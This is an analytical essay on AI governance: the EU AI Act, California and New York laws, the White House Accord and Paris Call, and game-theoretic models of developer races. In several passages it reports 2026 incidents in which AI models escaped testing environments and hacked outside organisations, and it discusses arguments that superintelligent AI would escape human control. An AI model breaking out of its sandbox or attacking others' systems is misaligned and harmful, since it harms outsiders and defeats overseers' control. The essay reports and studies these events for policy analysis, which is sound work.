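# Limits of regulation and international coordination as safeguards for advanced AI development

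## The rules and agreements in place, and what they are for

Frontier developers are the companies and state bodies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments fear that such models could help people build biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems on a large scale, or act in ways their makers cannot stop. Since 2023, governments have responded with statutes, declarations and negotiated promises. Many people regard law and international agreement as the main safeguard available, but sceptics expect both to fail where failure would do the most harm.

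### Why a developer may accept too much risk

The usual argument for outside restraint is economic and holds even if nobody is reckless. A company that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, while much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such a harm an externality. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of a disaster by *q*. The disaster would do total harm *H*, but the company can lose at most *A*, roughly everything it is worth. Society gains from the precaution whenever *qH* is greater than *c*, but the company gains only when *qA* is greater than *c*. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore skip a precaution that costs between *qA* and *qH*, even though society would gain from it.

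In an invented example, a round of safety testing costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand. The testing saves society $1 billion on average, but it saves a company worth $100 billion only $100 million, a third of what the company pays for it.

Competition makes this worse. A company that stops to test may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The company counts all of that lost business, but for society much of the money has only moved from one firm to another. If every firm had to stop for the same tests, most of this extra cost would disappear, which is the basic case for a common rule over individual good intentions. This calculation is incomplete. Delay also harms society by keeping useful models from people who would benefit from them, and managers may want to avoid a disaster for reasons unrelated to the company's value.

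Events in 2026 fit the argument on a small scale. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The companies' tests harmed outsiders. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. That is one newspaper's account of one company, and it doesn't show how often commercial pressure overrides safety concerns. Basu also gives a counterexample, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident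 safety decisions".

### The kinds of restraint

An advance rule is a condition that a developer must meet before any harm occurs, such as testing a model or publishing a safety plan. It counts as broad regulation when it applies to a whole class of models or developers rather than to one use or one harm. Liability lets whoever is harmed sue afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages should make developers careful beforehand. It is attractive because no official has to predict what will go wrong. But liability is subject to the limit *A* in the calculation above, because a court cannot collect more than a company has, and somebody must be able to prove what caused the damage.

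The choice between the two is partly about timing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law compels a company to make. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how each company plans to handle risk as its models grow more capable. External assessment means that people outside the company judge its risks, and it matters a good deal whether the company hired them, invited them or had to let them in. A treaty binds states, which then have to bind the developers on their own territory. It needs verification,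 a way for each party to check that the others comply. As of December 2026, no treaty limited how capable a model anyone could train.

The table gives the position in that month.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any provider with a model on the EU market | Offering the model; stricter duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall |
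| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Training or releasing such a model; a critical safety incident | State emergency office receives reports; Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | New office in the state's financial regulator; Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
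| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies that signed | Training and deploying frontier models | The company's own staff, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies that signed | Signature | Outside testers "where appropriate" | None |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Nobody yet | None | None | None |

### The EU AI Act

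*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls the EU's AI Act the most globally prominent instrument for governing AI. Its drafters borrowed from European product-safety law, in which a maker shows that a product meets the rules before selling it. Late in the negotiations they added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots and AI agents. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers providers outside Europe that place a model on the EU market, including the large American developers.

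Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could do harm across the EU market, must also evaluate the model under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

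The EU AI Act places models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in a stricter class. The Commission can change this training-compute threshold as the technology develops (Article 51, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The threshold is awkward to design because computation is only a rough proxy for danger.

Duties as general as "assess and mitigate" don't specify what a company should do in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can cite the Code as proof that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic,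 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The Commission had no power to punish anyone under these rules for the first year, until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for the Act, can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the fines apply to intentional or negligent breaches, and refusing access or supplying misleading information is itself a breach. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

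If the company in the earlier example has yearly sales of $20 billion, its maximum fine is $600 million. The testing cost $300 million and was worth $100 million to the company, so the fine closes the remaining $200 million gap only if the company thinks its chance of paying the maximum is above one in three. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether companies expect the AI Office to notice a breach and act on it, and the Office is small for the job. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside the companies (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

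The Commission can also impose heavier penalties than fines. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Losing the European market could easily cost a large developer more than 3% of one year's sales, but the threat deters companies only if they believe the Commission would take a popular product away from Europe's own citizens and businesses.

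The first test is under way. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open that month or in January, Stanciuc writes. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

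The case may depend on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 obliges providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October of which provision governs a model that breaks out of a test and hacks somebody else's computers. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act covers that stage. If the experts are right, the EU's strictest AI duties would not apply when a developer harms outsiders during testing.

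The EU has delayed its AI law's obligations for "high-risk" systems, but not its duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, extended the high-risk deadlines. High-risk systems include AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education, and safety components in certain products. Their obligations now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

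### California and New York

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and is mostly a disclosure law. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model, including how much it used outside evaluators. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require a developer to hire an outside auditor, and it gives no official the power to hold up a release.

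New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but its duties do not begin until 1 January 2027.

By the earlier calculation, a $1 million penalty would not persuade a company to spend $300 million on tests, even if the company were certain to pay it otherwise. If these laws change behaviour, they must do so in another way. Once a company has published a safety plan, its employees, customers, investors and future opponents in court can compare the plan with what the company did. That scrutiny may influence the company more than the fine. It is less effective if the plan promises little, and SB 53 lets the company choose how much risk it will accept.

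### The White House Accord, the Paris Call and the United Nations

The federal government took a different route. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signers as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

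1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
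4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

On paper, the third layer goes further than SB 53, which requires companies only to disclose their use of outside evaluators. But the accord sets no consequences for breaking it. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Its signers and backers interpret it differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

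International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His call is not binding. The EU is also pressing for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, Uuk notes, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has said it will take time.

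### Where the two sides part

Sceptics raise three doubts about these rules and agreements. Broad rules cannot anticipate every way in which a new kind of model might cause harm. Outsiders who assess an AI company see too little, and depend on it too much, to judge its risks reliably. And a single developer or state that stays outside the rules or breaks them could build the dangerous model that everyone else agreed not to build. Defenders answer that coordination is necessary because no developer can safely slow down alone, that it has worked against other dangers, and that it can reduce the risk without being perfect.

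## The case that regulation and treaties will fall short

The sceptics' doubts about foresight, outside assessment and holdouts are independent of one another, and people who share all three still disagree about what to do instead.

### Rules that come too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the sociologist David Collingridge described a dilemma that many sceptics still start from. The information problem is that while a technology is new, a government could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. The power problem is that years later, when the effects are plain, other technologies, jobs and habits have developed around it, and changing it means changing them too. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes Collingridge as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has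 become costly and slow".

For advance rules on AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An advance rule works only if its authors know which harms it must prevent.
2. While a kind of AI is new and easy to redirect, nobody knows this.
3. Once the harms are visible, businesses and governments depend on the technology and resist changing it.
4. Therefore early rules will miss their target, and late rules will be hard to impose.

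The EU AI Act gives some support to the second and third premises. According to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. ChatGPT was released midway through that period, in November 2022, and the drafters had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken those rules because they feared for their competitiveness. The dilemma delayed and weakened the rules but did not prevent them, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

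Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, and to learn by trial and error while mistakes did little harm. A later paper, *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, argues that his dilemma is not a true one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends judging separately what regulators know about a technology and how far they can control it, which can point to ways of managing the risk. But it counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and general-purpose AI fits that description rather well. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge without engaging with his arguments in much depth, so citing him does little to settle the question.

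More recently, Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that waiting for better information would not help, because a rule changes what it regulates. Paz objects to risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems into levels of risk and sets duties to match. This approach assumes that officials can list the harms beforehand and that risk is a property of each system. Paz thinks harm usually comes from the way a model, a business, its customers and the rules interact. For example, a program that summarises documents looks harmless, but it could cause harm if a welfare office used it to decide whose payments to stop.

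Companies can also adapt to a rule by splitting a product into parts that each fall below a threshold, passing the risk to their customers, or moving the work to another country. Compliance then rises while the harm moves somewhere with less monitoring, and on this view finer risk categories will not solve the problem. How much harm moves this way has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from general properties of complex systems. A rule that pushed half the harm elsewhere would still have prevented the other half. Paz wants governments to keep regulating, but to treat each rule as an experiment, simulate how companies will respond to it, and revise it as they learn.

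Because legislators can't foresee every harm, they face an awkward choice between broad duties and precise rules. A broad duty, such as the EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, can cover a harm that nobody has thought of, but it gives companies little guidance and makes a breach hard for regulators to prove. A precise rule is easier to follow and enforce, but it misses some cases. The EU AI Act's precise rules may have missed the summer's breakouts from testing.

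Even a precise rule, such as a training-compute threshold, can miss models it was meant to cover and catch models that are no longer near the frontier. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of image-recognition performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If that rate held for frontier models, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train when legislators set the threshold would take about 10²³ five years later, and would escape the rule with its capabilities unchanged. Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ uses about a hundredth of the computation that they do.

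### Regulators that depend on the companies

To enforce even a well-worded rule about dangerous capabilities, a regulator has to learn what a model can do and what its developer did about it. The developer has the model, the computers to run it and the people who understand it, and it has a commercial reason to withhold bad news. Sceptics conclude that the regulator will be able to act only on what the company chooses to disclose.

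Chatham House supports this argument by comparing budgets:

| Who spends | On what | How much |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Implementing and enforcing the AI Act | €1 billion |
| United Kingdom | Its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 | £100 million over two years |
| Largest data-centre operators, worldwide | Capital spending in 2026 (industry estimates) | $527 billion |
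| A frontier developer | Capital for one future training run, as OpenAI's chief executive projects it | $100 billion |
| Digital industry | Lobbying in Brussels in 2025 | $175 million |

Chatham House says the British sum is less than the major labs spend in a week. It adds that regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers report or the access they volunteer.

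The $527 billion comparison overstates the sceptics' case, because most of that money buys chips and buildings. Regulators need only enough to test models properly and pay people who can do it, just as a food inspector does not need the budget of the food industry. £50 million a year would pay 200 specialists £250,000 each, although it would leave nothing for computing. The 36-person size of the AI Office's evaluation unit is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the $527 billion, because governments could afford many more people and have not hired them.

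One part of the claim is also out of date, at least in Europe. Chatham House wrote that agencies cannot compel wholesale disclosure of training data, model designs or safety tests, but the AI Office has had powers of this kind since August. It may still be unable to make good use of what it gets.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about the breaches of summer 2026, which shows that companies sometimes disclose bad news. But the Commission still had to ask them how many incidents there had been, and outsiders cannot count incidents that a company doesn't disclose. Independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR can narrow this gap, but only as far as companies give them access.

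### Rules that stop at the border

A law binds the developers a government can punish. The EU can threaten a company that wants European customers, but it has little power over one that trains its models abroad and sells them elsewhere. Aguirre lists two such gaps in the AI Act, its weak enforcement over American firms and its exemption for military AI. He adds that a developer can generally avoid a local ban on development by moving. A treaty would reach further if the main states joined it, though Chatham House thinks rivalry between the United States and China rules out an enforceable treaty for now.

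Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives an unusually explicit version of the argument that developers and states will fail to restrain themselves together. The paper sets out five conditions for this kind of failure, and they do not all have the same standing:

1. **Several independent actors.** No single one can solve the problem alone. Dasdan offers this as a plain observation about laboratories, companies, universities, states and open-source groups.
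2. **A choice between restraint and racing, in which racing harms the others.** The two-way choice is a simplification. That rivals feel pressure when one developer speeds up is an observation, but that racing endangers everybody rests on an assumption about the technology.
3. **Dominance.** Racing pays better whatever the others do. Dasdan argues for this informally: if rivals hold back, the racer may capture the whole market, and if they race, a developer that holds back becomes obsolete.
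4. **A better outcome that everyone misses.** All of them would prefer universal restraint to a universal race. Dasdan argues for this too, on the assumption that the most advanced systems pose an existential risk that would strike the winner along with everyone else.
5. **Difficult enforcement.** No world authority exists, developers can hide training runs and copy software, and promises are hard to believe. This is Dasdan's own qualitative judgement.

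The theorem in the paper uses only the third and fourth conditions. If both hold, universal racing is the only Nash equilibrium (the only combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing their own choice alone), and it leaves every player worse off than universal restraint would. The proof is short, and proof-checking software has verified it. It is still an open question whether AI development meets the two conditions. Dasdan says the paper argues for them without deriving them from a model, and that the real situation may be an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to.

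In an invented example, two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If one gets ahead, it gains 10 units of value and the other loses 10. In a disaster, each would lose 100. In the first version, each developer that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. In the second, the first to race adds 15 points and the other adds only 5 more, as might happen if one dangerous model is nearly as bad as two.

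| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if each racer adds 5 points of risk | Payoff if the first adds 15 and the second 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Hold back | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Hold back | Race | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 − 15 = −25 |
| Race | Race | −10 | −20 |

In the first version, a developer does better to race whatever the rival does, because racing yields 5 rather than 0 if the rival holds back and −10 rather than −15 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and end up at −10, when they could have had 0. In the second version, a developer does better to race if the rival races, but to hold back if the rival holds back. Mutual restraint can therefore last without any penalty for racing, as long as each developer expects the other to stick to it.

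So greater danger can make coordination easier. The assumption that supports the fourth condition, that the risk is so large even winners should fear it, also weakens the third. The danger has this effect only if developers believe in it and act on that belief, which Dasdan doubts.

The companies' public statements fit the fourth condition. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe how the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked on 30 November for limits that would bind them along with their rivals. But asking requires little of a developer, and a developer would ask for this in either version of the game, so the requests do not reveal which one the companies are in.

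Repetition can also rescue cooperation in the first version. Suppose the developers agree to hold back, and agree that everyone will resume racing after the first breach that anyone detects. Let *G* be the one-off gain from cheating, *v* the amount each loses per round once cooperation collapses, *ψ* the chance that the others detect a cheat, and *δ* the weight that a developer gives to the next round relative to this one. Dasdan proves that the agreement holds exactly when

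(1 − *δ*)*G* ≤ *δψv*

for every developer. With the first version's payoffs, *G* is 5 and *v* is 10. A patient developer, with *δ* at 0.9, will keep the agreement even if the others would catch only 6% of breaches. At 0.5 they must catch half. Below one third no amount of detection is enough, because the developer cares too little about what happens next. That is roughly the position of a developer who expects the next breakthrough to decide the contest for good, and the sceptics' case is much stronger if this is how the race will end.

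Nobody has measured *δ* or *ψ* for AI developers. Earlier versions of the paper included the persistence of the race in the theorem, but the November 2026 version presents it only as a hypothesis. Dasdan also ranks AI governance as harder than climate change or nuclear security on a "Tragedy Index", but Dasdan both devised the index and assigned the scores.

Dasdan's hypothesis predicts that voluntary pauses will fail or collapse quickly, national rules will drive development elsewhere, and treaties will fail over verification. A verifiable voluntary pause of a year or more by the major developers would count against the analysis, as would a global cap on computation that nobody broke. Nothing close to either has happened. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which suggests that a leading developer can accept a short delay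 but is not evidence that it could accept a year-long one.

Philosophers have added two reasons to fear even one developer outside the rules. The first is the unilateralist's curse, in which many actors can each act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The second is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some inventions would by default let a few people devastate civilisation.

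### What sceptics would do instead

People who put technical safety research ahead of law argue that an inexpensive method of making models safe might reach developers whom rules cannot, because developers would adopt it for their own benefit. This depends on the research succeeding before dangerous models arrive, and on the method being inexpensive and quick enough that a developer in a hurry would still use it. Dasdan replies that safe AI would still give an advantage to whoever built it first, so the race would continue, and that laboratories close to a breakthrough may skimp on checking. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman doubt that technical success would be enough. In the memo that VandeHei and Allen quote, they wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

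Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He starts from a similar thought and concludes that nobody should build AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. He argues that competition, and the systems' ability to design better versions of themselves, would soon turn such AI into superintelligence. A controller needs about as many possible responses as the thing it controls has possible behaviours, and people would have far too few. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if company rules required everyone to follow the fern's wishes, the fern would have little control. He says his conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes that the formal results are less thorough than that, and he leaves open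 the possibility that a very different design could be proved safe.

Aguirre is a sceptic about the EU AI Act, which does not stop anyone from developing superintelligence, and he warns that new large-scale regulation may take longer to put in place than the time available. But his remedy is more law:

- a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the computation behind any AI model's output, and a second cap on how fast a model may run;
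- strict liability for systems that combine all three dangerous properties, so that developers pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault;
- licences that demand stronger guarantees of safety as capability rises;
- an agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

He thinks governments could enforce the caps because a handful of companies make the specialised chips. His position depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable even if aligned, and on governments being able to limit computation worldwide. If governments can't do that, his ban has the same problem with holdouts as every other rule. The cap would also restrict developers much sooner than it seemed when he proposed it. In March 2025 it was above anything anyone had trained, but by EconoTimes' figure the leading models have now reached it.

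Other sceptics think broad regulation would do harm even if it worked. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, responded to a proposal to set safety standards for the most capable models and license their development. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made incapable of harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the public away from the model itself and offer a narrow service instead. He warned that this would leave full access to a few licensed companies, which would know more than the governments supervising them. Everyone else who wanted power would try to steal a model, train one in secret or take over the licensing board. Howard preferred to regulate uses, such as AI in medicine, and to keep models open so that the many people who want to defend against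 misuse could study them.

Howard's case requires both that open access helps defenders more than attackers and that developing a model hurts nobody until somebody uses it. The breaches in the summer of 2026 count against the second premise, because they happened during testing, before any customer was involved. Howard could answer that running a model in a test is a use, but then a rule about uses would have to cover tests inside the laboratory, which is close to what he wanted to avoid.

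Training costs have also changed. Howard estimated that a competitive model would cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. If a training run comes to cost the $100 billion that Altman projects, only a few companies and states will be able to afford one, whether or not licences are required. Howard and Aguirre also disagree about what hardware training requires. Howard thought volunteers could train large models together on gaming computers, so limits on computation would require policing people's homes. Aguirre thinks frontier training still needs specialised chips with very fast connections between them.

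David Sacks is an influential proponent of the objection that regulation serves incumbents. When Amodei published his plan for mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and government power to block training, Sacks called it regulatory capture, in which the companies a rule should restrain shape it to their own advantage. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, but the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $20 million compliance bill would take 0.1% of a company's sales if it sold $20 billion a year, and 40% if it sold $50 million. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and says that big business has no need to capture rules that it created.

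Incumbents' support for a rule is a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't show that the rule is useless. The strength of the objection depends on where the rule sets its threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would reach well beyond the largest laboratories, as Sacks says, whereas California keeps its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The drawback of a threshold like California's is that small models can be dangerous too, as safety advocates point out, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

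Sacks would rather let product liability and the market discipline developers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to slow down voluntarily if they wished, without an approval regime or an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". The EU will test part of this idea from 9 December 2026, when it begins treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, though it is also keeping its advance rules. Liability works as Sacks hopes only if the worst harms are small enough for a developer to pay for. He appears to think the danger is exaggerated. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic".

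## The case for coordinated restraint

Defenders of common rules accept much of the sceptics' account of a race between developers but draw a different conclusion. They argue that if competition makes every developer less careful, one company's good behaviour will not solve the problem, so the remedy has to be a limit that also applies to its rivals.

### How a race erodes safety

An early mathematical version of this argument, which later work still builds on, comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

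1. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

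The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If it is large, a team gains little by skimping.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so the expected benefit is *εse*/*μ*. The team wins one time in *n*, and each win is now more likely to end in disaster by *ε*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

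*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Enmity lowers safety because losing hurts more. Extra teams lower it because a team in a large field seldom wins, and so seldom bears the danger it adds, while the advantage from skimping stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its caution depends on its lead, *Δ*. The runner-up could overtake by accepting a safety level lower than the leader's by *Δ*. That stops being worthwhile once the leader's own safety is down to *Δ*/*e*, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

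| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. The ranking of the other two cases can change when enmity and *μ* are low. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

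Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims. Their result on information complicates the case for laws such as SB 53 that rely on disclosure. A rule that shows each company how close its rivals are, without limiting what any of them may do, could make the race more dangerous. Yet companies that want to agree on a limit need to know something about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

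The percentages follow from the assumptions, so only their direction is informative. Each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could respond to each other. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices. Chief executives with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently, but the result suggests that a developer's caution depends partly on what it has seen its rivals do.

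### What a common speed limit might achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference a common rule could make. The model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When a single research share is set for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

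Requiring safety spending without limiting speed reduces risk much less than a coordinated pace does. If every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. Gan similarly expects that the White House Accord will not slow anyone down, because its audits leave each company with as much to gain from speed as before. A laboratory that adopts the coordinated pace alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

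Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates, and whoever arrives first wins a commercial prize. The prize explains about 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk, averaged over both orders of removing the two causes. Liability makes a developer pay for the danger but leaves the prize, the larger cause, in place.

The numbers describe a scenario and depend heavily on its inputs. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would use half their computing power for capability research. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, produces that behaviour. The coordinated pace also serves only the laboratories' joint interest and ignores what everyone who could have used the better models would lose by waiting another 51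 months.

Delay reduces risk in this model because safety research continues during it. A year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If the research produced nothing useful, slower development could simply mean living with dangerous systems for longer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main uncertainty in any promise to cap both risk and delay. In one of the paper's scenarios, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety and then develops at full speed. Its risk falls to 8%, with customers losing 13% of the services they would have had over five years, but only if safety research is productive enough.

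If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race worse, but the teams in their model learn who is ahead without learning how the leader did it. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely, and their findings reach foreign rivals.

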